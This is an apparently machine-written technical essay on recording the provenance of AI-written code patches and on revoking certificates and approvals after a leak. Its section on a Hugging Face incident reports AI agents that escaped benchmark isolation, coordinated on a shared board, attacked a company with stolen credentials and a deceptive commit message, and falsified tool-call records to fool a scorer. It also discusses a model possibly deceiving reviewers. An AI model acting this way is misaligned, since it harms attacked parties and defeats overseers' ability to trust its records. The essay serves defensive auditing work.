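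Wiz published its account in August and blamed Copilot Autofix, an AI tool that proposes security fixes. Autofix's documented contribution to the pull request was a fix to a different file. Snowflake had then *squashed* the pull request, combining all its commits into one that listed Copilot as a co-author. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* explains that the co-author credit records participation in the pull request and does not establish who wrote the faulty code.

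After an internal review, GitHub said that a human had written the contributions behind the flaw, and that Autofix had neither reviewed nor contributed to them. Wiz corrected its post on the evening of 17 August to say that Copilot checked the merged change and missed the flaw, and that "It's unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted." Wiz's chief technology officer went further in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*, saying that Copilot had not created the lines and that "Just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough."

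The two companies still disagree about whether Copilot reviewed the lines. Part of the disagreement seems to be about names, since the scan that missed the flaw is part of GitHub Advanced Security, and Wiz attributes the scan to Copilot. Neither account fully establishes who wrote the lines. The public history shows which commit introduced them, but not whether the human author typed them or copied them from a chatbot.

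Squashing can also break the link between a patch and its records. The unsafe lines first appeared in commit 094038e and went into service in commit 4a1b8ce, which the squash merge created. A session record that contains only 094038e would not match any commit in the repository's main history.

Visual Studio Code produced a simpler error by crediting Copilot with commits it had no part in. In March 2026, version 1.110 introduced a setting, off by default, that adds Copilot as a co-author when a commit contains AI-generated code. A Microsoft product manager then proposed changing the default to "all", the broadest option, and a colleague merged the change on 16 April without a release note, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS. Developers complained that Copilot's name was appearing on work they had done without it. TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*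 reports that Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119, released on 6 May.

The reversal could not correct commits that already had the line. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, an issue from the mobile-phone standards body 3GPP, is a request to give one such commit a proper message. Git computes a commit's hash from its message and the previous commit's hash, among other things, so changing the message changes the hashes of that commit and every later one. Certificates and session records that refer to the old hashes then no longer match any commit in the corrected history. It's safer to record a hash of the change itself as well, because a new message doesn't alter it.

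Conversely, an agent's patch looks entirely human-written when the agent commits under a developer's name with the co-author line switched off. A company therefore shouldn't use co-author lines to establish whether an AI wrote a patch.

### A record for P4

Kainan and Hershman propose two linked documents. The *session log* lists the prompts, the model's reasoning and replies, and every tool call with its result. The *process evidence* is a short signed statement that connects one or more of these logs to a commit by listing their hashes. Software creates it after the commit, since the commit's identifier doesn't exist when the session starts.

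Their format doesn't include a certificate, so the company in the example would have to add one. A sufficient record for P4 might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry for P4 |
|---|---|
| Patch hash | 4be1…, applied to state s₃ |
| Commit after merging | 7d20c4a |
| Session | S2, with no parent session |
| Model | Requested "auto"; answered by example-coder, version of 3 February 2026 |
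| Deployment | Hash of system prompt, tools and permissions, c07a… |
| Instructions | Ticket 512, "Let each region set its own export destination", from R. Costa |
| Files read | The export routine, the settings file and one page of internal documentation, each with its hash |
| Tool calls | 14 calls with results, including two edits and one test run that passed |
| Session log | Storage location and hash, 91d3… |
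| Reviewer | M. Okafor, approved |
| Certificate hash | e85f…, for a certificate that assumes the settings file lists internal addresses only |
| Time | Session from 09:12 to 09:47, patch accepted at 11:05, 17 March 2026 |

With this record, the company knows that a person asked for configurable destinations, so S2 didn't come up with the idea. It also knows that S2 didn't open the scheduler that P2 had changed. Both facts help the company judge whether the model was following a plan, and neither is visible in the patch.

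Kainan and Hershman require process evidence to name an accountable owner and the software that ran the agent, but they make the model, the tools and the reviewer optional. A company that distrusts its code producer should require all three and reject any patch that arrives without them. Kainan and Hershman recommend a gate that blocks code when the evidence is missing. They work for JFrog, which sells the kind of registry that would store these records, and their paper describes the system without reporting any results from its use.

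*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, adapts the quality rules for nuclear software to AI-written code. Each commit includes a statement of how much an AI contributed and a link to an issue that explains the purpose of the change. A readable log of the session goes into the repository with the code. Automatic checks look for this information before anyone can submit the commit. An independent human must also review the change, and an AI reviewer does not count. The group used these rules to add two test cases to a program that simulates tritium in fusion reactors, which shows that the method can work on a small scale.

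The optional fields in Kainan and Hershman's format also include a prose summary of the work. A summary saves time, but one written by the model can't replace the log. Leith checked the factual claims that Claude made to its user during the development of a 21,000-line program and found that roughly one in every four or five replies contained at least one inaccuracy. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact and 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem. As far as anyone knows, Claude was not trying to deceive its user in those conversations, and a model with something to hide would presumably be less accurate.

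### What each kind of record can prove

Several existing formats could hold parts of the record for P4. Agent Trace, an open format from the makers of the Cursor code editor, links ranges of lines in a file to the conversation and model that produced them. An *in-toto attestation* is a signed statement that a named step produced a named output. *SLSA build provenance* uses the same structure to describe how a build service turned source code into a finished program. An *append-only log* accepts new entries and makes any change to old ones detectable.

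| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Trace | Which conversation and model a tool credits with certain lines | Whether the tool is right, or which session deleted lines that are now gone |
| in-toto attestation | That the holder of a particular key signed this statement about the patch | Whether the statement is true or complete |
| SLSA build provenance | Which source version and build process produced the running program | Who or what wrote the source |
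| Append-only log | That an entry existed by a certain time and has stayed the same since | Whether the entry was true when someone added it |

Agent Trace comes closest to what the company needs for P2 and P4, but it records authorship by line, so like git blame it does not meet P5. The company needs a record for each patch as well as for each line.

Kainan and Hershman note that a valid signature doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact, or that the facts are true. Signing a record also doesn't prevent someone from deleting it. If the record for P5 has disappeared, the signatures on the other seven records don't help trace P5, which is another reason to refuse any patch that has no record.

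The usual way to build an append-only log is a *hash chain*. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, a system for recording what coding agents do, compute each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it. If *e*ᵢ is the entry at position *i*, *H* is the hash function and ∥ means "followed by", then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *e*ᵢ).

If someone changes the entry for P4, its hash no longer matches, and the mismatch carries through to every later entry. Khan and K S's prototype checks about 126,000 entries per second, so it can check a chain of 100,000 in less than a second.

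But whoever controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, or delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. To prevent this, the company has to regularly give the latest hash to someone else. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) describes a system that does this by publishing hashes on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of well under one US cent each. The system is a small trial with 14 entries on a test network. For anyone who only needs timestamps, Santos recommends cheaper and more mature services such as Rekor, a free public log.

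Santos notes that publishing a hash makes it possible to detect later rewriting, backdating and deletion, but an operator can still invent a record and then publish its hash. The company also has something to gain from a convenient record, because after a leak it might prefer to blame the model or the model's provider rather than its own reviewer. If it published the hash of P4's record on 17 March, it can show that it didn't write the record after the leak.

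### How much real sessions leave behind

Khan and K S also examined 45 real coding sessions from April to October 2026, containing 102,233 raw records and 20,577 tool executions. Nineteen of the sessions (42%) spanned more than 24 hours. Some monitoring tools keep only the last 24 hours or the last two mebibytes of a transcript, and 48.1% of the data in these sessions lay beyond the two-mebibyte limit. A company relying on such a tool could lose the start of a long session, which usually includes the original instructions.

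The study also shows why a record needs the result of each tool call as well as the request. The agents tried to change files 3,548 times, and 40 of those attempts did not succeed, so a log of requests alone would include edits that were never made. Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, 186 of them (58%) without any test or other check in between. In the record of P4, "test run passed" should therefore come from the test program's output, not from the model's account of it.

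Khan and K S also found 24 pairs of sessions in which one had used files from the other. The median gap between writing a file and reusing it was 8.8 days. Linking sessions that started within ten minutes of each other identified only six of the 24 pairs, while comparing the files themselves identified all of them. To trace harm that developed across sessions, for example by checking whether S5 built on the work of S1, the company needs hashes of what each session wrote and read, because the session times will be of little help.

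These figures come from a small workplace sample, and other teams may work differently. On a larger scale, the main difficulty is missing sessions. Leith examined SWE-chat, a dataset that links session transcripts to commits in 205 repositories. The median repository had eight recorded sessions, and 17.6% had only one. In 57.1% of the repositories, the dataset attributed no commits to an AI. People may well have written most of that code, but that would be hard to check with so few recorded sessions. AIDev, a much larger dataset, covers 932,791 pull requests from AI agents but has no session transcripts.

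Because Leith's dataset contains all 25 sessions, 678 user instructions and 210 commits behind the 21,000-line program, his tools could trace individual blocks of code back to the instruction or discovery that prompted them. The transcripts also include mistakes that are missing from the commit history. In 14.3% of cases where Claude generated code, tests caught a real error before Claude committed the code. But one developer kept these records for a few weeks, which is much easier than keeping them across a large company for years.

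### The Hugging Face investigation

In the summer of 2026, investigators had to work out from stored records which AI sessions had done what, and on whose instructions, in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack between 11 and 13 July. The agents attacked a running system directly, and the case involved no dormant code or certificates.

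For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Many transcripts were millions of words long, so the team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free.

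The team could attribute most of what happened from the records. It chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The result suggested that sessions in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team noted that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI later provided an overlapping set of 1,196 from a broader search. Most transcripts still lacked a small part of the session's activity, partly because some agents' machines had been reset. The team estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the team reconstructed when each action took place and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

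The agents chose their own names, which also caused confusion. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Two agents had used it, and the second had sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 sessions, nine had received work that originated with the second agent. The task OpenAI gave those nine sessions would not explain everything they did, so a record of instructions has to include messages from other agents.

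About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents' stated aim was to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer rather than later investigators, but this makes little difference to an investigator because the transcript is wrong either way.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers after the incident. That is an understandable precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the team from querying the model or rerunning the sessions. A company should decide in advance who may use a withdrawn model for an investigation, and under what restrictions. If it rents the model, it also needs the provider's agreement.

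The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that read the transcripts for the investigators. METR acknowledges that it had no reliable protection against Sol misleading it. It noticed no lies, but found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one session, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious pull request to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding, inaccurate commit message. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A company investigating P5 should use a different model to read the transcript of S3, and a person should check the passages that matter.

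### Keeping the record out of the session's reach

A session must not be able to write its own record. If session S3 could edit its log, the log would be no more reliable as evidence than the commit message, because the model under suspicion could have written both.

The record should therefore be kept on a system the session can't access. At OpenAI, some agents could change logs on their own machines, but METR found no case of an agent altering OpenAI's separate transcripts after the fact. The Idaho group stores session logs in the repository, which doesn't meet this requirement by itself because anyone who can submit code can submit a log with it. That may be acceptable for developers the laboratory trusts, but for an untrusted model, software outside the session has to create and sign the log.

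Separate storage doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the falsified records show. The agents couldn't reach OpenAI's transcripts, but some were still wrong because a recorder can faithfully store false information. The company can reduce this risk by recording the same event in more than one place. The Git server keeps a copy of the patch S2 submitted, the build machine keeps the result of the test run, and the network equipment keeps a list of connections. If S2's log includes a test run that the build machine never performed, the company knows it can't trust the log.

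Where the recorder sits also matters. Kainan and Hershman describe one that attaches to the software running the agent and another that sits between the agent and its models and tools and records what passes through. They note that the agent can influence controls inside its software. A recorder on a separate machine therefore seems better for an untrusted producer, although it misses anything the agent does without going through it.

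### How long to keep the records

Dormant code can easily outlast the records of who wrote it. Some of the malicious NuGet packages were built to wait almost four years or more before activating. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. Writing ordinary business software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so many companies won't have even that duty.

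Providers often keep records for less time. OpenAI has normally kept the logs it uses to detect API abuse for up to 30 days, and Claude Code has by default deleted transcripts from the user's machine after the same period. If P8 arrives eight months after P4, the transcript of S2 would have been gone for seven months under a 30-day rule, and even a six-month rule would have led to its deletion two months before the leak.

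Keeping every record until the company retires the whole system is safer than keeping each one only while its patch's code is in use. The second rule works for P2 and P4 but fails for P5, which left no code. The short signed records take up almost no storage, but full session logs are much larger, and a company may be tempted to delete them and keep only their hashes. A hash can confirm that a surviving log is genuine, but it can't restore a deleted one. The company would still know that S2 wrote P4 in response to ticket 512, but it would lose the model's reasoning.

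Keeping full logs also creates a privacy and security risk. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of their 45 sessions. Sessions can also record customer data, private messages and remarks that a developer never expected anyone to read years later. An archive of every session would attract thieves. European data-protection law also requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. Publishing the logs increases the risk. Santos warns that his system stores its contents publicly and permanently, so a company would have to search its logs for secrets before uploading them.

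Khan and K S avoid most of this by leaving prompts, reasoning and tool output out of their log. They also replace anything that looks like a credential before storage. The log takes up 20% of the space of the raw transcripts, and their search found no credentials in it. Such a log can connect P5 to S3 and show which files S3 changed, but it can't show whether someone had told S3 to remove unused code, which is what the company most needs to know about P5.

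A reasonable compromise is to keep the short record in the append-only log and store the full transcript separately, encrypted and with secrets removed. Someone outside the development team would hold the key, and the company would open a transcript only for an investigation. If it later has to delete the personal data in S3's transcript, it can destroy the key. The hash stays in the log, so the company can still show that the transcript existed on a certain date, but no longer what it contained.

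## Revoking certificates and the approvals that rest on them

The company knows which four patches made the leak possible and which sessions wrote them. It now has to decide which of the eight certificates, C1 to C8, to stop accepting. All eight are still true statements about what happens *if* the settings file lists only internal addresses, so the company can't decide by looking for false ones.

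Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes certificates that tie source code to the results of automated audits, and lets those who rely on the results decide how much to trust them. Likewise, when the company revokes a certificate, it withdraws its decision to run code because of the theorem but does not change the theorem itself.

### Three reasons to revoke

The most obvious reason to revoke a certificate is that one of its assumptions has failed. All eight certificates list the assumption about the settings file, but a certificate can list an assumption that its proof never uses. P1, P3 and P7 have nothing to do with exports, so the company can show that they open no new way out of the network, whatever the file lists. The proofs for P2, P4, P5 and P8 did use the assumption, and P6 relied on it through P4. C8 is the worst case because its assumption was already false in the state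 it described, so it never gave the company any reason to think that state was safe.

If the company undoes P8, the file will list only internal addresses, so the failed assumption will be true again and the certificates will once more imply that the system is safe. They would still be a poor basis for running it, because P5 deleted the only code that enforced the assumption. C2, C4, C5 and C6 should stay suspended until something else enforces the assumption or there are new proofs that don't rely on it.

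The policy may also have been too weak. If the company adds a rule that no patch may put an outside address in the settings file, only P8 fails. If the new rule instead says that records may not leave the network, whatever the file lists, P5 is at fault, because before P5 the check would have refused an outside address. P8 can't break this rule, since it edits only the file. The choice of policy therefore determines which patch counts as faulty. In both cases the old certificates remain true of the old policy, but the company needs a new proof for every patch it wants to keep.

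Finally, the company may stop trusting the producer. This affects approvals but not proofs. Suppose a reviewer approved P5 because the model reported in session S3 that nothing in the system needed the check. If the S3 transcript shows that the model had read a comment explaining what the check was for, the approval has lost its basis, even though the proof in C5 is still valid. If the company stops trusting the model altogether, it has to repeat every review in which someone relied on the model's claims.

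### Recording what each certificate relied on

To work out which certificates must be revoked along with another, the company needs to know what each one relied on. The certificates as first written are too coarse for this. C7 covers all of state s₇, including P4's code, so it would have to be revoked along with C4 even though P7 has nothing to do with exports.

This problem is familiar in security certification. In *Secure Software Development in the Era of Fluid Multi-party Open Software*, Pashchenko, Scandariato and colleagues (2021) note that a small change can mean certifying an entire application again. They suggest starting from the previously certified state and certifying only what changed, but their vision paper offers no tool for this.

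With proofs, the company can divide the claim into steps. The step for P7 is

Safe(s₆) ⇒ Safe(s₇),

which means that if the system was safe before P7, it is safe afterwards. The whole system is safe if it was safe at the start and every step holds. The company then records only what each step used:

| Certificate | What its step relied on |
|---|---|
| C1, C3, C7 | No other certificate, and no assumption about the file |
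| C2, C4, C5, C8 | The assumption about the file |
| C6 | C4, for the claim that the export routine sends records only to permitted addresses |

Most proof assistants can list the axioms and earlier results that a proof uses, so software can fill in much of this table. For approvals, someone has to write down what the reviewer relied on at the time, such as a test result, a colleague's advice or the model's own description of the patch.

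### How a revocation spreads

Database researchers have faced the same problem. In System R, an early relational database from IBM, a user who created a table could let others read or change it, and could also let them pass these privileges on. In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, Griffiths and Wade (1976) proposed that when a user takes back a privilege, the result should be the same as if that user had never granted it.

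The rule is harder to apply when a user has the same privilege from several people. Griffiths and Wade handle this by giving each grant a timestamp. In one example, user X receives the right to delete rows from B at time 20 and from C at time 30, and passes it to Y at time 25. B then revokes his grant. Without that grant, X would have had no right to delete rows at time 25, so Y loses the right, while X keeps it because of C's grant. Y keeps the right to read the table, because X had also received that right from A at time 15 and could have passed it on at time 25 without B's grant.

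Grants can also form loops. Suppose A, who created the table, grants a privilege to X, X grants it to Y, and Y grants it back to X. When A revokes the first grant, X still seems to have the privilege from Y, but Y had it only from X. A simple check for other sources would let both keep it. Griffiths and Wade's procedure follows the grants around the loop and removes them all, along with one that X made to a fourth user.

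They also decided that if someone makes the same grant twice, the system should ignore the second one. Ronald Fagin showed in 1978 that this was a mistake. Suppose A grants X a privilege at time 10, and X grants it to Y at time 20. C, who holds the privilege independently, also grants it to X at time 30, and X grants it to Y again at time 40. If A then revokes its grant, Y should keep the privilege, because X's grant at time 40 rests on C's. But the system stored only the first of X's grants to Y, which depended on A's, so Y loses the privilege. Fagin corrected this by storing both grants. A company should likewise record a second approval of a patch it has already accepted, even though the second approval has no immediate effect.

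For certificates, the rule is that after revoking C4 the company should accept exactly what it would have accepted without C4. The rule covers only the record of acceptances, so the company can't use it to work out what would otherwise have happened. If the company had rejected P4 in March, the model might have built the report feature differently or not at all.

Timestamps matter less for proofs than for database grants. A user can't pass on a privilege before she has it, but a proof from April can rest on a result that the company first established in June, provided the result supplies what the proof needs. *Truth maintenance*, a method Jon Doyle developed at MIT in the late 1970s for programs that reason from beliefs that may change, treats support this way. The program stores each belief with its justifications, and the belief is "in" if at least one justification is valid and "out" otherwise.

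*Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, a lecture slide, gives the steps for updating these labels. The program lists every belief that a change might affect and temporarily sets aside their labels. It then looks for a *well-founded* justification for each one, meaning a chain of reasons that never leads back to the belief itself. The program labels a belief "in" if it finds such a justification and "out" if it doesn't, and passes each change on to the beliefs that depend on it.

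Combining the two ideas gives a procedure for certificates:

1. On accepting a certificate, record every certificate, assumption and approval that it relied on. If it has two independent sets of support, record both.
2. To revoke a certificate or an assumption, mark it and record the reason.
3. Suspend every certificate that relied on a marked or suspended item, and repeat until there are no more.
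4. Restore any suspended certificate that has a complete set of support among the items the company still accepts. Repeat until nothing changes.
5. Try to certify the remaining patches again with a new proof or review. Revoke the certificates of those that fail.

The result of this procedure can also be defined formally. Let *R* be the revoked certificates and *B* the assumptions and judgements that the company still accepts. Before any new proofs are added, the surviving certificates are the smallest set *S* such that a certificate belongs to *S* if it isn't in *R* and at least one of its recorded sets of support lies entirely within *S* ∪ *B*. Choosing the smallest set excludes two certificates that have only each other as support, since neither can enter *S* first.

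The one exception is that two components in an assume-guarantee proof can soundly rely on each other if each relies only on what the other did earlier. The company should record such a pair as a single certificate, because the procedure would otherwise drop both whenever it suspended them.

### The eight certificates after a revocation

Suppose the company revokes C4 alone. C6 relied on C4 and has no other support, so the procedure suspends it. C1, C3 and C7 relied on neither certificate and are unaffected. C2, C5 and C8 also remain in force, which is the wrong result after a leak, because all three depend on the same failed assumption as C4. The company therefore also has to revoke the assumption.

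It must then make the system safe without trusting the file. An engineer writes a replacement export routine, P4′, which rejects any outside address. The table shows the status of the certificates before and after the replacement.

| Certificate | After the company withdraws the assumption | After P4′ replaces P4 |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C3, C7 | Stand | Stand |
| C2 | Suspended | A new proof is possible, because the routine refuses outside addresses whoever starts it |
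| C4 | Revoked | The new routine has its own certificate, C4′ |
| C5 | Suspended | A new proof is possible, because P4′ makes the old check redundant |
| C6 | Suspended | A new proof is possible if P4′ provides everything the report feature needs |
| C8 | Suspended | A new proof is possible, but the company has undone P8 |

C6 doesn't become valid again automatically. The report feature may need more from the export routine than safe destinations, such as a count of the records sent or a particular file format. The company has to build P6 with the new routine, test it, and check a new proof that relies on C4′. If the report feature can't work with P4′, someone has to rewrite the feature, and the rewritten version needs a certificate too.

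As the last row shows, even P8 complies with the policy once the new routine is in place, because the scheduler would start the export and the routine would reject the address. A new certificate for P8 would be valid, but it wouldn't explain why the outside address was there. The company should find that out before it accepts the patch again, because the answer matters for judging the model even if the system is now safe.

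The procedure works only if the company removes the revoked assumption from the checker's list before rerunning the proofs, because otherwise all eight will pass again.

### When a revocation should not spread

*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a form of revocation that doesn't cascade to Griffiths and Wade's system. This revocation takes a privilege from one user without removing the grants that user made to others.

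A company can't treat C6 like this, because C6's proof used C4 and now has a gap, but it can treat some approvals this way. If a reviewer loses the right to approve patches because she has moved to another department, the company has no reason to reopen the patches she approved, but it does if she loses that right for approving patches without reading them. *Revocation postulates*, a paper on how revocation schemes should behave, likewise says that when users have abused their rights, it makes sense to delete the permissions they issued as well.

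The paper also describes a framework by Hagström and colleagues that separates three choices. *Propagation* is whether a revocation reaches the people the user passed the permission to. *Dominance* concerns permissions the user has from someone else, and *resilience* is how permanent the revocation is.

All three choices arise for P5. Propagation determines what happens to later patches that relied on C5. Dominance determines whether a second reviewer's approval can keep P5 approved after the company withdraws the first. Resilience determines whether the model can submit P5 again with a new certificate. If the only problem was the failed assumption, a second approval that didn't rely on it should count, and so should a new certificate. If the company thinks S3 deceived its reviewers, it should allow a new certificate only after a person has investigated the session, and count a second approval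 only if that reviewer didn't rely on S3's account either.

### When nobody recorded the dependencies

Many companies will have no table of what each certificate relied on. They can try to reconstruct one from the code, but some dependencies leave little trace there. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) compares two ways of including a library in a program. Java builds usually copy the library into the finished package, where a scanner can find it. *Static linking* can instead make a C library part of the program's own machine code, where a simple scan won't recognise it. The paper's tool finds the C library by following a record of what went into each build, so it helps only where such a record exists.

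Suppose the company has revoked C4 and doesn't know what C6 relied on. It can suspend every later certificate, C5 to C8, because any of them may depend on C4. Or it can search the code for uses of the export routine and suspend only C6. The actual dependencies lie somewhere between these two answers:

certain dependencies ⊆ actual dependencies ⊆ possible dependencies.

In this case the search happens to find the right certificate. It would have found nothing if P6 had contained its own copy of the export code or had read a file that the export routine wrote.

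Suspending too many certificates creates unnecessary work, while suspending too few leaves the company running code without a valid argument that the code is safe. For machine-checked proofs, the company should suspend everything that may depend on C4, because a computer can run the checks again overnight. Human reviews are harder to repeat. Reviewing three hundred later patches at half an hour each would take 150 hours, and tired reviewers may approve patches without much thought.

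A status between valid and invalid is useful for approvals. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels earlier results "valid", "invalid" or "unresolved". A company could mark a doubtful approval as unresolved, stop new patches from relying on it, and begin the new reviews with code that handles customer records. This covers only patches that may depend on a revoked certificate, and doesn't settle how many unrelated patches from the same model to suspect.

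### Repeating only the checks that a change affects

Two papers from 2026 propose ways to decide which earlier results remain usable after a change. In *Matoi*, Wang (2026) considers an AI agent that refunds a customer $73 and sends a notice to an internal helpdesk. Before the agent acts, software analyses what the refund workflow would do. If someone then changes a dashboard's colour theme, the analysis still applies. If someone redirects the notice to an outside address, the software has to repeat the analysis, and the agent can't send the notice without permission for the new address.

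A third change, lowering the refund limit to $40, is the closest to the problem with certificates. The analysis is still entirely correct, but the company no longer allows the refund. Wang therefore separates reuse of an analysis from permission to act, just as a company must separate the validity of C4 from its decision to accept P4.

Wang built this system and tested it on scripted tasks. Reusing earlier results reduced the total cost by 3.49% in JavaScript and 1.79% in Python, compared with repeating every check on the same compact input. In each language, the results for five of the twelve groups of tests were consistent with no saving. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company and has not been peer reviewed. Wang does not claim a new general algorithm and credits earlier work on *abstraction-carrying code*, a relative of proof-carrying code, in which the consumer stores checked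 results with their dependencies and updates only the affected ones when a new version arrives.

The framework from Wang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology is broader, but most of it is only a design. It covers AI agents that change engineering models, such as a model of a battery's cooling plate. If an agent changes the plate's shape, a simulation of the old shape may have been correct and properly approved, but it doesn't show that the new plate will stay cool enough. The framework therefore marks earlier results for another check when something they depend on changes.

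The team built prototypes of selected parts. None of the 29 cases in one test ended in a hazardous change, but the paper describes this as a test of whether the software followed its specification, not an estimate of its safety. Neither paper tested withdrawing proofs about a shared codebase.

Matoi saved so little by checking selectively that a company with eight certificates might as well recheck all eight. Selective checking is more useful when each check needs a reviewer's time or a long search for a new proof.

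### Withdrawing a whole session at once

If the company decides that S3 deceived its reviewers, it will want to withdraw every certificate from S3 without listing them one by one. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that does this for cars, which broadcast signed messages about their position and speed up to ten times a second. To make a car hard to track, the system gives it at least 20 certificates for each week. A three-year supply is more than 3,000 certificates, and a revocation list with a separate entry for each one would soon become too long for cars to store.

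The system avoids this with a chain of secret numbers, one for each week. In simplified form, it computes each number from the previous one with a hash function *H*:

*s*ᵢ = *H*(*s*ᵢ₋₁).

Anyone who has one week's number can compute the later ones but not the earlier ones. Each certificate includes a value that depends on its week's number. To revoke a car from week *i* onwards, the authority publishes that week's number, *s*ᵢ, so that other cars can recognise all the revoked car's certificates from then on. They can't link its earlier certificates to each other, so the driver's past journeys remain private. The full design combines two chains of numbers from separate organisations so that neither organisation can track a car by itself.

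A software company's needs are different, because the setup patches have already been made. If the provenance records include the session, the company can withdraw everything S3 wrote by adding a single entry for S3 to its own list. It needs something like the hash chain only if it publishes its certificates and doesn't want outsiders to see which patches came from the same session. It could then publish the first number in the session's chain, which would identify all the session's certificates. The date from which the revocation should apply is a separate decision.

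In the example, sessions S1, S2, S3 and S5 wrote the contributing set. Four entries withdraw C1 to C5 and C8, and the procedure then suspends C6, leaving only C7. C1 and C3 were unrelated to the leak and their proofs are as good as before, so the company can restore them once a reviewer has read P1 and P3 without relying on the model's descriptions.

Labels offer a similar way to withdraw approvals. Griffiths and Wade let users attach a label to a grant. Revoking that grant also removes the grants the recipient made under the same label, even if the recipient has the privilege from another source. If the company labels every approval that relied on S3's statements, it can withdraw them all together, including approvals of patches that other sessions wrote.

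The company should sometimes withdraw approvals by system prompt or reviewer rather than by session. If a system prompt told the model to remove unused code, the company should withdraw the approvals of every session that ran with that prompt. If a reviewer approved patches without reading them, the company should withdraw all of that reviewer's approvals, regardless of who wrote the patches. The company can select approvals by session, system prompt or reviewer only if its records include that field.

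The vehicle system also puts a revoked car on an internal blacklist so that it can't obtain new certificates. The design has no way to undo a listing, and a car can return only by repeating the whole enrolment process. A company should similarly block a suspect deployment from submitting patches, or the next session could submit P5 again a few minutes later.

Group revocation can do a lot of damage if it is misused or done by mistake. Brecht and colleagues list widespread false revocation as a possible attack on their system, and restrict each revoking authority to its own group of devices. In a company, one wrong entry could suspend hundreds of patches that its products need. It would be sensible to require two people to approve each group revocation and to let no AI session make one.

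### Revocation does not remove anything

Revoking C4 changes an entry in the company's records, but the scheduler keeps running with P4's code in memory until someone stops or restarts it. System R checked a user's privileges once per transaction, so a revocation after that check similarly had no effect until the transaction ended. Griffiths and Wade also did not try to stop authorised users from copying data to places where others could read it.

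The leaked records are a similar problem. The company can ask the recipient to delete them, warn its customers and change any passwords the records contained, but it can't undo the leak.

The code also remains in programs the company has already built. Any installer or server image it made from states s₄ to s₈ contains P4, and those from s₅ onwards lack the check that P5 deleted. Some of these may be on customers' machines. Soeiro and colleagues' rules for tracing attacks cover this kind of spread. Under these rules, for example, if malicious code compromises a build machine, every program from that machine counts as malicious. The company can likewise use its build records to list the affected versions, and then replace them or tell customers to stop using them.

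Wang and colleagues warn that restarting an agent's work from an old checkpoint can bring back results that were later found invalid. Similarly, if the company restores a server from a backup of s₇, the unsafe combination of P2, P4 and P5 returns. A deployment tool should therefore check the revocation list each time it installs or restores something.

To deal with the code itself, the company can isolate it, roll it back or repair it.

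| Response | What the company does in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Blocks the export machine from reaching any outside address | The unsafe code stays in place, and safety depends on the block |
| Rollback | Returns to s₄, the last state with the check | It loses P6 and P7 along with P5 and P8 |
| Repair | Replaces P4 with the new export routine, P4′ | It takes longest, and the new code needs a certificate |

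Isolation should come first because it is quick and doesn't require anyone to understand the four patches. It also lets the company support the suspended certificates again, by replacing the assumption about the settings file with one about the network block, which the model cannot edit. Someone still has to monitor the new assumption, because a network engineer might remove the block a year later when it never seems to stop anything, which is how the company lost the check in P5.

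A full rollback to s₄ is safe even if someone later puts an outside address in the file, because s₄ still has the check that rejects such addresses. But it discards useful work and possibly security fixes, and the older code may not be able to read data the newer version saved. In this example, the company can undo only P5 and P8, which restores the check and the correct settings file while keeping P6 and P7. Undoing a single old patch is harder when later patches have changed the same lines.

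Repair is the best long-term solution here, because in P4′ the check is part of the export routine and nobody can mistake it for separate, unused code. The company could let the same model write P4′, since a valid proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. But someone other than the model should write the policy and list the assumptions, since the proof relies on both without checking them.

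## Lessons from code signing on dating and delivering a revocation

A revocation needs an effective date and has to reach every machine that might run the code. The company in the example hasn't settled the date or the means of delivery. Commercial software publishers have faced both problems for more than twenty years, because they sign their programs and sometimes have to revoke the signatures. Researchers have measured how often these revocations go wrong.

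### What a signing certificate covers

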